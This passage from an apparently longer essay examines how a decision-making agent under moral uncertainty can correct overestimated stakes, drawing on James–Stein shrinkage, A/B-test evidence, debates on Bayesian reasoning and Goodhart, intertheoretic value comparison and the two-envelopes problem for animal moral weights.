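Another way to learn a prior starts from a theorem about total error. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein gave a formula for three or more independent normal estimates with the same known error variance. It moves the estimates toward an initial guess, and the expected total squared error is lower than for the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show that the formula follows naturally from *empirical Bayes*, which means estimating the prior from the data. For k estimates with error variance 1 and an initial guess m, it is

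m + (1 − (k − 2)/Q)(s − m),

where Q is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and m. If the true values vary around m with variance τ², then (k − 2)/Q averages 1/(1 + τ²). This is 1 − B, so the James–Stein formula is the posterior mean with an estimate in place of the unknown B.

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. They took each player's batting average after 45 at bats, transformed the averages to make the error variances equal, and moved each one toward the mean of the 18 to predict the player's average for the rest of the season. They estimated from the data that B was 0.21, so about four-fifths of the variation was noise. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

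One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, the player at the top. He had hit .400, the formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Earlier seasons had already shown that Clemente was exceptional, but the formula treated him as an average player who had been lucky. Efron and Morris warn that although shrinkage reduces the total error, it can make the expected squared error for a single component up to about k/4 times as large. They therefore limit how far any estimate may move. One version of this limit gave Clemente .334 and cut the total squared error further, to about 4.5.

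If a hypothesis really does have exceptional stakes, shrinkage learned from ordinary hypotheses may understate them. This error matters more to an agent that maximizes a mixture than to a forecaster who cares about total error, because a single hypothesis can decide the agent's choice, and that hypothesis will usually be one with an extreme estimate.

### When the errors differ in size

The 18 players had the same number of at bats, so shrinkage left their order unchanged. Efron and Morris also studied the rate of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes differed greatly. The city with the highest estimate had an estimated rate 29% above what its age distribution would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced this excess to 3.5%, and the city dropped from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest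 estimate had an excess of 21%, with a standard error of 4 points. Its excess fell only to 19%, which moved it into first place.

An agent would want this kind of correction for a hypothesis whose stakes are very hard to estimate. But Efron and Morris could calculate the standard errors from the sample sizes, and they had 36 cities from which to estimate the prior. An agent may have only a handful of hypotheses and a rough idea of how large its errors are.

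A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of how little one can learn from a few estimates. One of ten boxes of gold coins is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The commenter recommends the box labeled 50, then reveals that the other nine contain 45 coins each.

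Someone who tries to reach this answer by learning the prior from the nine noisy labels could choose either box, depending on which of two standard methods they use. The labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, while the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. The first method subtracts one variance from the other, which gives τ² = 5 and B = 0.07, so the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4 and the box with 50 looks better. The second method, the James–Stein formula adjusted for having estimated the mean from the same data, gives B = 0.30, so the label of 60 shrinks only to 52 and its box still looks better.

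In *The optimizer's curse*, published in July 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls how he, Rogard and Lu handled the problem in decision trees in a 2007 paper. To avoid evaluating every branch in full, they analyzed a random sample of evaluations. In simulations, they compared two ways to correct the tree's inflated value, a parametric bootstrap and hierarchical Bayes. A parametric bootstrap generates artificial data from a fitted model, in which the true values are known, and measures how far the usual procedure's estimates are from those values.

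Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler also used hierarchical Bayes, but for one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his paper covered many choices between two options. He sees both as cases of the same principle and thinks Smith and Winkler made a much better case for its importance. An agent that repeatedly decides between two value hypotheses is closer to the setting of Gelman's paper. It could learn its prior by pooling the estimates from those decisions, as long as the estimates didn't all repeat the same judgment.

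### Protecting extreme estimates: evidence from A/B tests

Mudd and colleagues work at Meta, which tests changes to its products by showing them to randomly chosen users or advertisers. These *A/B tests* are well suited to studying shrinkage because a company runs thousands of them and can repeat some. Launching the changes with the best results leads to the usual overestimate of their effects.

Their method, *Bayesian hybrid shrinkage*, starts by learning one prior variance, τ², from past experiments. Ordinary, or *global*, shrinkage would apply it to every experiment. The hybrid method instead gives each experiment its own prior variance, which depends on its estimate s:

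(s² + τ²)/4.

The prior mean is zero, so a large estimate widens its own prior and shrinks less. With τ and σ both equal to 1, global shrinkage halves every estimate, while the hybrid method changes them as follows.

| Estimate | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |
| 100 | 50 | 99.96 |

Mudd and colleagues prove that the reduction approaches zero as the estimate grows. They intend this, because they want to preserve the strongest signals.

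In the simulations, global shrinkage was unbiased among selected experiments when its prior was correct, and no other method could be expected to beat it. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, it did worse than no shrinkage because it shrank large effects that were real. The hybrid method outperformed the raw estimates in these tests. Global shrinkage also deteriorated when launches depended on two correlated metrics but the correction used only one. The no-disappointment proof requires the posterior to account for everything that influenced the choice, and here it left out the other metric.

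They also examined 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference between the estimate and the repeat result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 with the hybrid method (21% lower). The repeat results contain noise too, so no method could have reduced the difference to zero.

The same figures appear in a shorter version by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), which also reports that 90% uncertainty intervals contained the repeat result 92% of the time for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. So shrinkage improved the estimates but not the coverage of the intervals, which was already good.

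Shrinking extreme estimates very little makes sense for A/B tests. Each result is an average over many units, about 940 in these experiments, so its error is close to normally distributed and its standard error is known. An estimate ten standard errors from zero is very unlikely to be noise. An estimate of moral stakes has no such standard error, and an extreme value may mean that the agent has misjudged its own reliability.

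### The running example on a log scale

In the running example, the common hypothesis (credence 0.95) has estimated stakes of 10 and the rare one (credence 0.05) has estimated stakes of 1,000. Because errors in stakes are probably multiplicative, we apply the formula to the natural logarithms of the estimates.

Suppose the agent's prior over stakes has a median of 10 for both hypotheses, and τ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of true stakes. The logarithm of the error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the common hypothesis and 2 for the rare one, so estimates are typically within a factor of 1.35 of the truth for the common hypothesis and 7.4 for the rare one.

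With τ = 1, about two-thirds of hypotheses have true stakes within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The calculation for the rare hypothesis is:

1. B = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.
2. The logarithm of the estimate exceeds that of the prior median by ln(1,000/10) = 4.61. The agent keeps a fifth of this, or 0.92.
3. The posterior median is 10 × e^0.92, or about 25.
4. The mixture uses the mean. When the logarithm of a quantity is normal with variance v, its mean is e^(v/2) times its median. Here v = Bσ² = 0.8, so the expected stakes are 25 × e^0.4, or about 37.

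The estimate for the common hypothesis equals the prior median, so its posterior median stays at 10. Its expected stakes rise to 10.4 because some uncertainty remains. The common hypothesis therefore has a weight of 0.95 × 10.4 = 9.9, and the rare one has 0.05 × 37 = 1.9. The agent now takes action A instead of B.

For wider priors, the steps combine into

expected stakes = m × exp(B × (ln(s/m) + σ²/2)),

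where m is the prior median.

| τ | B for the rare hypothesis | Its median stakes | Its expected stakes | Its weight | Weight of the common hypothesis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25 | 37 | 1.9 | 9.9 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 | 272 | 13.6 | 9.9 | B |
| 3 | 0.69 | 242 | 970 | 48 | 9.9 | B |
| 4 | 0.80 | 398 | 1,970 | 99 | 9.9 | B |

With τ = 3, correcting the estimate hardly changes the expected stakes. With τ = 4, it almost doubles them.

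With τ = 4, shrinkage still lowers the median from 1,000 to 398, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the true stakes are below 1,000. But the posterior is heavily skewed. The true stakes can't be more than 1,000 below the estimate, but they could be tens of thousands above it. The 3.6% chance that they exceed 10,000 accounts for half of the expected value.

The prior has the same skew. With τ = 4, its median is 10 but its mean is 10 × e^8, or about 30,000. The agent's estimate of 1,000 was therefore lower than the average stakes it expected beforehand. If this prior is right, the true stakes will average 1,970, as the agent's corrected figure predicts, although they will fall below that figure about 81% of the time because occasional enormous stakes raise the average.

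With a wide lognormal prior, a less reliable estimate can also lead to higher expected stakes. Suppose both hypotheses had estimated stakes of 10 and τ were still 4. The common hypothesis would have expected stakes of 10.5 and the rare one about 50, only because the rare one's estimate is less reliable and so doesn't rule out enormous stakes. In the toxoplasmosis data, by contrast, the prior was normal on the original scale, and unreliability counted against the city with the highest estimate.

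These figures assume that the agent's estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If the estimates were instead unbiased in the sense that their error factor averages 1, most of them would be too low, and the agent would have to adjust them upward. With τ = 1, the rare hypothesis's expected stakes would be about 56 instead of 37, and the common hypothesis would still outweigh it.

The hybrid method would reverse that result. Applied to the logarithms with τ = 1, it widens the rare hypothesis's prior because the estimate is so far from 10. The weight B on the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.58 and the expected stakes rise from 37 to about 460, so the agent would take action B. Although the method improved predictions at Meta, here it would remove most of the correction to the estimate that most needed checking.

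With ordinary shrinkage and the original assumptions, the agent's choice changes when τ is about 1.8. The common hypothesis wins narrowly if two-thirds of value hypotheses have stakes within a factor of six of the median. If stakes vary a little more, the rare hypothesis wins, even if nothing else about the two hypotheses changes.

The agent could hardly learn τ precisely enough from other hypotheses. Suppose the true τ is 1 and the agent has estimates for ten other hypotheses, each with a log error of 2. The variance of the log estimates should be 1 + 4 = 5, but the standard error of that variance in a sample of ten is about 2.4. After subtracting the error variance of 4, the agent would conclude about one time in six that τ is above 1.8, and would then take action B.

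## Where could a prior over stakes come from?

A company that chooses projects for their high estimated value later learns how much each one earned. After enough projects, it can compare its estimates with the results and work out how far to shrink the next estimate. An agent that acts on a moral theory never gets such results. If it pays for better housing for hens because their suffering might matter a great deal, it can count the hens and observe their behavior, but it can't learn from any observation how much was at stake.

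The agent can eventually check its forecasts of how many animals a decision will affect and for how long, but not its judgments of intensity or its conversions between theories. In the earlier example, independent tenfold errors in these four factors typically put the whole estimate off by a factor of 100. If the agent learned from its record to get the count and the duration exactly right, the estimate would still typically be off by a factor of about 26.

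Other people's estimates add some information. If ten people independently estimate the same stakes, the spread of their answers indicates how large their individual errors are. It doesn't show errors they share, such as a tendency to overrate suffering that resembles their own. This matters for an agent that learns its prior from many estimates. If a shared error is larger for some hypotheses than for others and the agent overlooks it, the agent will mistake the error for real variation in stakes and shrink its estimates too little.

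### Does Bayesian reasoning remove the error?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. An agent that picks the option with the highest posterior mean can't predict disappointment from its own prior, but that prior may be wrong. Someone who has watched the agent for years might notice that its highest estimates are still too high after shrinkage. Demski therefore asks for *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size.

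A Bayesian agent can become calibrated through experience if one of the hypotheses it considers is true. Demski thinks this assumption, called *realizability*, is unrealistic for an agent that is a small part of the world it is trying to model.

Suppose true stakes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The agent considers only 1 and 2 as possible standard deviations for its errors. Even if it learned the true stakes in thousands of cases, it would settle on 2, the closer of the two. It would then keep half of each estimate when it should keep a fifth. An estimate of 10 would become 5, although the true stakes behind such estimates average 2. A record of the true stakes behind past estimates near 10 would reveal the mistake, but the agent never considers that its errors could have a standard deviation of 4.

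In the comments, Demski imagines an agent whose options with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would mark these options down, and its new top choices might be options with scores of about 0.989. He accepts that a correction can't affect the choice if it comes last and preserves the order of the scores. A correction can affect the choice if the agent uses the scores in an intermediate step. The agent uses stakes estimates this way, because it still has to multiply them by its credences.

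Calibration also guarantees only that the agent will eventually correct its errors, so the agent may still misjudge extreme values it has rarely encountered. The problem is worse for stakes, because an agent that never learns the true stakes has no record to calibrate against, whether or not it is Bayesian.

Demski argues that a prior broad enough to give the true hypothesis a reasonable weight may still not protect it, because a hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against others, not the share of resources it receives. If every hypothesis scores actions from 0 to 1, the true one needs more than half of the total weight to be guaranteed any influence on the agent's choice. With less, the agent could still choose the worst possible action under the true hypothesis if that action scored well enough under all the others.

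In the mixture, the true hypothesis can lose this protection if the agent overestimates a rival's stakes. Suppose the true hypothesis has credence 0.6, its only rival has credence 0.4, and both have the same true stakes. The true hypothesis should then get 60% of the weight. If the agent overestimates the rival's stakes by a factor of two, the true hypothesis gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%.

Demski was responding to Stuart Armstrong's claim that Bayesian uncertainty could defeat Goodhart effects. In the comments, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary but thinks he can achieve it. He defines the desired utility function as the result of a constructive process, with explicit assumptions about how observations should change the agent's view of human values. The correct preferences are then among the candidates by definition, as long as the set is massive enough. He adds that the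 agent doesn't have to anticipate every future problem, as long as its values let it recognize a problem when one arises.

Armstrong also disputes the threshold of one half, which he says applies only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable would sharply reduce utility under the true hypothesis, the agent has a strong reason not to sacrifice it completely.

Demski still prefers not to assume realizability. In practice an agent may not have a large enough set of hypotheses, and he doubts that humans have exact utility functions. He accepts that further assumptions could limit the damage, but would rather base them on how the agent learns its hypotheses. Hypotheses that fit the same data about human preferences should agree on a lot, which makes it hard to satisfy some while completely failing others, though he doesn't think this is quite enough.

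Designers could give the stakes of a hypothesis a true value by defining them constructively, for instance as the figure that a panel of people would reach after a month of study. The agent could predict the panel's answers, convene the panel for a sample of cases, and learn how reliable its predictions are. It would then have the data it needs for shrinkage. But if the panel overestimates the stakes of some theories, calibrating to its answers would reproduce the overestimate, so avoiding the problem would depend on the designers' choice of procedure instead of the agent's prior.

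### Is a rough prior better than none?

Chris Smith worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that a Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with plenty of data on both its estimates and the measured results. Charities and their funders seldom have such data, because few programs have been rigorously evaluated, few funding decisions begin with an explicit estimate, and many of the causes are new.

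He borrows the term *wrong-way reduction* from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that requires something people usually don't have, which in this case is the prior.

Chris Smith illustrates the difficulty with an atheist who puts the probability of an all-powerful god at 2%. The atheist probably couldn't explain why he chose 2% instead of 4% or 0.5%, and other atheists might answer 10%, 1% or 0.001%. These probabilities are all low, but they can have very different implications in an expected-value calculation. Smith first puts the chance that whole-brain emulation (running a mind on a computer) will arrive in his lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then thinks again and says 1 in 100, and finally compromises on 1 in 1,000.

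Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem because, as Chris Smith puts it, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." The rule is sensible when someone is looking for a friend who is one block away in an unknown direction, but it is a poor way to predict the effect of a vitamin at three times the dose that researchers have studied.

The same is true of stakes. Suppose an agent knows only that a hypothesis's stakes are between 1 and 1,000. If it treats every number as equally likely, the expected stakes are about 500. If it treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, they are about 145. What it knows gives it no reason to prefer either prior.

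Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested using intuition as a prior because it draws on far more information than a person can list. Chris Smith agrees that intuitions deserve attention but doubts that they are priors. He argues that anyone who could describe a prior distribution could do the formal calculation, and Karnofsky said that such calculations are rarely reasonable. Smith thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound like a general mathematical method.

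In the debate that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the correction replied that the optimizer's curse is only the predictable part of the error, and the correction removes that part. The estimates may still be wrong, but the estimate for an option picked at random could be wrong too. Critics answered that this only moves the difficulty to choosing a prior, since different priors that all seem reasonable may favor different actions.

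The defender's argument holds for a fairly wide range of mistaken priors. Suppose an agent knows the typical stakes but not how much stakes vary. It should keep a fraction B* of each estimate's distance from the typical value, but it keeps a fraction B instead. Its expected overestimate of the winner is then proportional to B − B*, compared with 1 − B* without shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore reduces the size of the expected error whenever B is between 2B* − 1 and 1. If the agent should keep less than half of the distance, any amount of shrinkage is better than none, and if it should keep 80%, shrinkage does harm only when it keeps less than 60%.

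A mistake about the typical value can do more damage. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, an agent that didn't shrink its estimates overestimated the winner by 0.60 on average. If it shrinks them by the correct fraction but thinks the typical value is 3 higher than it is, the average overestimate rises to 1.50.

Even a prior that removes most of the expected error may not settle which action to take. In the running example, someone who guesses that two-thirds of hypotheses have stakes within a factor of three of the median takes action A, and someone who guesses a factor of 50 takes action B. Both guesses would probably be as hard to defend as the atheist's 2%.

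### What would make a stakes estimate true?

So far we have assumed that each hypothesis has true stakes, even if nobody can discover them. Some philosophers think this assumption makes no sense when the hypotheses belong to different moral theories.

One can measure value within a theory by comparing gambles. Suppose that, on some theory, A is better than B, B is better than C, and B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Then A must exceed B in value by as much as B exceeds C. Such comparisons determine the ratios between all differences in value but not their absolute size, because multiplying all the theory's values by 1,000 leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. The choice of unit therefore seems arbitrary, and so does any claim that a unit on one theory is worth more than a unit on another.

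MacAskill and colleagues think this argument proves too much, because some comparisons between theories seem obvious. For example, one version of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. The theories differ only over animals, so it is natural to give humans the same value on both. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is then worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. Equalizing the range of values across the two theories would instead make 100 humans worth 100 on the humans-only theory but only 20 on the other, as if counting animals made humans matter less.

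People also compare moral views in everyday speech. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

To explain such comparisons, MacAskill and his co-authors defend a universal scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't depend on any particular theory. They compare it to mass. Two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object, and it makes sense to ask which mass is greater. Some philosophers hold that objects have their masses intrinsically, and that one object is heavier than another because of the masses they have. If choiceworthiness is similar, a hypothesis has definite stakes that an agent can overestimate.

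A universal scale would make the optimizer's curse meaningful across theories, but it wouldn't tell an agent what stakes are typical. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. MacAskill and his co-authors point out that the enormous stakes of this hypothesis were no reason to think it would be less bad if true. They use the case to defend high-stakes moral theories against the complaint that they swamp their rivals. However, physicists could investigate Teller's hypothesis with calculations, and no comparable calculation would reveal the stakes of a moral theory.

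Deriving the conversion rate between theories from what they have in common is also difficult, because different cases can give different rates. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old, who then lives nine more years, is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. For a 64-year-old, the same nine years are worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. Matching the theories on the younger person makes a prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units, and matching them on the older person makes it worth about 16.5.

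Jacob Ross proposed working out the stakes from judgments about what to do. Suppose Kate has 20% credence that she must give much of her income to the poor and 80% credence in a common-sense view that lets her keep it. If giving is the right choice for her, the stakes on the demanding view must be at least four times as high. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this gets the explanation backward, because people compare the stakes first and judge on that basis that Kate should give. Ross's approach would also make the optimizer's curse hard to correct, because if judgments about choices determine the stakes, an agent has no independent facts about the stakes to check those judgments against.

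Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, offers a more limited account. He argues that theories with enough shared content form *comparability classes*, within which precise comparisons are possible. His main example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. If one unit of beauty is worth as much as one unit of pleasure on the theory that values both, the expected value of an option is

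pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is 0.7, an option with 4 units of pleasure and 30 of beauty has an expected value of 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 13. It beats an option with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty.

Clara can still overestimate how much pleasure or beauty an option will produce, but converting between her theories adds no further error. If she is unsure how much beauty is worth relative to pleasure, she can treat each possible exchange rate as a separate theory and assign it a credence. Tarsney extends the method to infinitely many theories whose exchange rates lie within limits. All of this requires the theories to agree on the value of pleasure. If Clara accepted one theory only on the assumption that value is objective and the other only on the assumption that people invent it, she would have no obvious reason to think the theories agree on this.

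Sometimes shared content gives a range instead of a single figure. Tarsney describes Simone, who is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some level of well-being twice the weight of everyone else. The second theory might give the worse-off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the better-off less. If the theory doesn't settle which, Simone can still reasonably hold that it gives the interests of the worse-off between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism does. A prior confined to that range would be easy to defend, and it would limit any overestimate of the conversion to a factor of two.

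MacAskill and colleagues doubt that shared content is enough. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to three theories. The first values pleasure and knowledge equally, and the second values knowledge and beauty equally. The third values beauty and pleasure, but counts a unit of beauty as worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory, a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge, which equals a unit of beauty, which equals two units of pleasure. Tarsney's account avoids this contradiction by requiring the agent to have an explanation of why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this assumes the agent must have beliefs about such comparisons, which a skeptic denies.

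Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be few and small. He suggests that an agent could maximize expected value within each class and use another rule, such as acting on its best guess, to choose between classes. The optimizer's curse would then apply within a class but not necessarily across classes.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, explains why comparisons across moral theories can seem arbitrary. Moral theories typically don't include comparisons between their values and those of other theories, so having credence in several of them doesn't seem to commit anyone to an exchange rate. Gustafsson finds no non-arbitrary rate between moral theories. The lack of an overarching scale is not his main concern, since currencies have exchange rates without any international currency behind them.

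If there is no such rate, an agent can't overestimate the stakes of one theory relative to another. In the running example, measuring the rare hypothesis in units ten times as large would reduce its stakes from 1,000 to 100 and its weight from 50 to 5, and the agent would choose action A. On the skeptical view, neither figure is more accurate, so no fact determines which hypothesis should have decided the choice or how much the agent overestimated the stakes. The optimizer's curse then can't be stated across theories, though it still applies within each one, for instance when a utilitarian picks the charity with the highest estimated benefit.

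Gustafsson argues that doing without comparisons has a drawback. He considers an agent with equal credence in two theories who is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other theory, while the second is worth 4 on both. If she always follows the theory she finds more plausible, she will choose the first option whichever theory the argument supports.

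Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it. Her policy therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, compared with 4 for always choosing the alternative. Her policy is worse on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing units across them. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid such comparisons have the same problem.

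### How does the choice of unit affect shrinkage?

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth as much as a chicken's and that it is worth 1,000,000 times as much. To average over these two hypotheses, the agent needs to hold the value of something fixed.

If an agent fixes the value of a human at 1 and thinks a chicken is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.000001, the chicken's value averages about 0.5, so a human is worth about 2 chickens. If the agent instead fixes the value of a chicken at 1, a human is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000,000, which averages about 500,000 chickens. The results differ because the average of an uncertain ratio is greater than the reciprocal of the average of the inverse ratio. Each method therefore gives a higher relative value to the species whose value it leaves uncertain.

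The choice of unit also changes the stakes. If the agent can save either one human or 1,000 chickens, the stakes are as follows.

| | A human is worth 1 chicken | A human is worth 1,000,000 chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | Save the chickens | Save the human |
| Stakes with the human fixed at 1 | 999 | 0.999 |
| Stakes with the chicken fixed at 1 | 999 | 999,000 |

The hypothesis that favors the chickens has 1,000 times the stakes of its rival if we hold the human's value fixed across both hypotheses, but a thousandth if we hold the chicken's value fixed.

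Suppose the agent has a prior over stakes with a median of 1,000, and its estimates are so unreliable that it moves each one halfway toward the median on a logarithmic scale. The estimate of 999 barely changes. With the human fixed, the other estimate looks unusually low, and shrinkage raises it from about 1 to about 32. With the chicken fixed, it looks unusually high, and shrinkage lowers it from 999,000 to about 32,000. The agent therefore treats the same hypothesis as underestimated in one case and overestimated in the other. Shrinkage narrows the gap between the two hypotheses from a factor of 1,000 to about 32, but it never reverses their order, so the choice of unit still determines which one wins.

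An ordinary change of units, such as from dollars to cents, doesn't have this effect. It multiplies every estimate and the typical value in the prior by the same factor, so the amount of shrinkage stays the same. But switching from humans to chickens multiplies one hypothesis's stakes by a million and leaves the other's unchanged. To compensate, the agent would need a different prior for each hypothesis, and it could choose these priors only if it already knew how the two hypotheses compared.

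Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, calls this the *two-envelopes problem*. In the original puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Someone who has picked an envelope reasons that the other is equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times what hers does. So she seems to have a reason to switch, and after switching, the same reason to switch back.

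In Tomasik's version, an agent can protect either one human or two elephants from pain. An elephant counts either as much as a human or a quarter as much, with equal probability. If the human's value is set at 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25. If the elephants' combined value is set at 1, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, also an average of 1.25. So if the agent measures value relative to whichever it plans to help, helping the other looks 25% better.

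Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. If the agent cares about one measurable quantity and is unsure only how much of it an elephant has, that quantity provides a common unit. If the agent is unsure what to care about, there are two utility functions and no correct way to scale one against the other, so he recommends against averaging them.

### Can human welfare serve as the fixed unit?

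Rethink Priorities, a research organization, faced this problem when its Moral Weights Project estimated the capacity for welfare of various farmed animals relative to humans. Derek Shiller defends the project by arguing that its uncertainty is mostly factual. Its researchers assume *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and study how brain size, behavior and other evidence relate to pleasure and pain. The theories in the project differ on what the evidence indicates, not on what has value.

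Shiller also defends fixing the human value at 1. Suppose the agent learned that a human is worth 1,000,000 chickens. It could conclude that chickens matter less than it had thought or that humans matter more, and the choice of unit amounts to choosing between these conclusions. Shiller thinks that people can choose by introspection. They know how much a pricked finger hurts, and a discovery about chickens wouldn't make it hurt more. The agent should therefore lower its estimate of the chicken's value.

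He acknowledges that many philosophers reject hedonism. For theories that disagree about values, he suggests calibrating on judgments they share for the same reasons, much as Clara does with pleasure.

Michael St Jules credits Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of starting from direct experience, and develops it in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He was very skeptical of such comparisons until late 2023, but now argues that people value their experiences directly, whatever turns out to produce them, so learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make anyone's pain matter less. On this view, uncertainty about animals is about whether they have something like these experiences. He compares finding out that they do to finding out that ice is water, which reveals that there is more water in the world without changing what water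 is worth.

St Jules discusses an example from Karnofsky in which a chicken has a 50% chance of mattering 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance of not mattering at all. If we fix the human's value, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse. If we instead fix the chicken's value, a human is worth 100 chickens on one hypothesis and infinitely many on the other, so the average is infinite. St Jules takes this as a further reason not to fix the chicken's value, since that value might be zero.

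Holding human welfare fixed doesn't provide a single unit, because people can be unsure how their own experiences compare. If an unpleasant feeling could matter either half or twice as much as a frustrated preference, the two-envelopes problem returns within a single person. St Jules proposes doing the calculation separately with each such experience as the reference point, then combining the results by a method that needs no common scale.

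He also derives a lower limit that holds whichever human reference point the agent uses. Suppose that, for every level of importance a human's welfare might have, a chicken's welfare is at least half as likely to reach a hundredth of that level as the human's is to reach the level itself. The chicken's expected value is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the human's. An agent could use this limit without knowing the rest of the distribution, though it would still have to justify the two fractions.

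A fixed human unit doesn't prevent extreme estimates either. Some philosophers have suggested that a brain may contain many overlapping conscious systems, whose number might grow exponentially with the number of neurons. St Jules notes that even a small probability of this could give a single whale more expected moral weight than all living humans. He finds this absurd and declines to act on it. In effect, he discounts an enormous estimate because it is far from what he considers plausible, as a prior over stakes would.

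Another objection involves intelligent aliens who reason in the same way. Humans fix the value of human suffering and think that an alien's suffering might matter half as much or twice as much. The aliens do the same with their own suffering and reach the same view of humans. Each species concludes that the other's suffering matters 1.25 times as much as its own, even if they agree on all the facts they can share. St Jules accepts this because neither species knows what the other's suffering is like, so each has evidence that the other lacks. He finds their disagreement no worse than other disagreements about what matters.

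Critics of Shiller's defense give the example of someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. Before she feels anything, she has no reason to favor humans or aliens. Yet she can predict that once she has felt pain, she will hold its value fixed and favor the aliens, regardless of how much it hurts. She might therefore pay now to switch her support from the aliens to humans, and pay again later to switch it back.

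Shiller replied that she would need a prior over how intense human and alien experiences might be, and that she would then update it on her own experience. But no ordinary probability distribution gives each species even odds of having double or half the other's intensity, whatever that intensity is. The probabilities would have to stay just as high at ever greater intensities, so they couldn't add up to one.

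With an ordinary prior, whom she should favor depends on how much pain she feels. Suppose she expects human and alien pain to have the same average intensity, and learning about one tells her nothing about the other. She should then favor humans if her own pain is worse than she expected, and the aliens if it is milder. To apply this reasoning to themselves, people would have to say how much they should have expected pain to hurt before they had ever felt any.

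## What can an agent do if it does not trust its prior over stakes?

An agent may have to act before anyone can say what prior over stakes it should use. If it shrinks its estimates anyway, the results depend on a prior it doubts. Other methods rely on inputs that may be easier to defend, such as a second estimate, a safety margin, a record of how people usually act, or later evidence.

### A second estimate

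Suppose the agent has two unbiased estimates of each hypothesis's stakes, with independent errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the agent can avoid disappointment without any prior if it uses one estimate to pick the winner and the other to value it. Only errors in the first set of estimates affect which hypothesis wins, and they are independent of errors in the second set, so the winner's second estimate is still right on average.

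Data scientists do the same when they choose a model with one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. The post warns that many are tempted to let the held-back data influence the choice, which brings the bias back. In the running example, suppose the agent first estimates the rare hypothesis's stakes at 1,000 and chooses action B, then gets a second estimate of 100. It now values B at 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the 9.5 for action A. If it switches to A, the second estimate has become part of the selection, and over many such decisions the second estimates for the chosen actions will tend to be too high. The temptation to switch is strong because an agent that stays with B knowingly takes the action that looks worse on the only estimate it didn't use to choose.

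An agent that cares mainly about choosing well should therefore average the two estimates. If they are equally noisy, averaging cuts the typical error by about 29% (a factor of √2). The table applies this to three hypotheses with equal credence and true stakes 1 apart, where a single estimate has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

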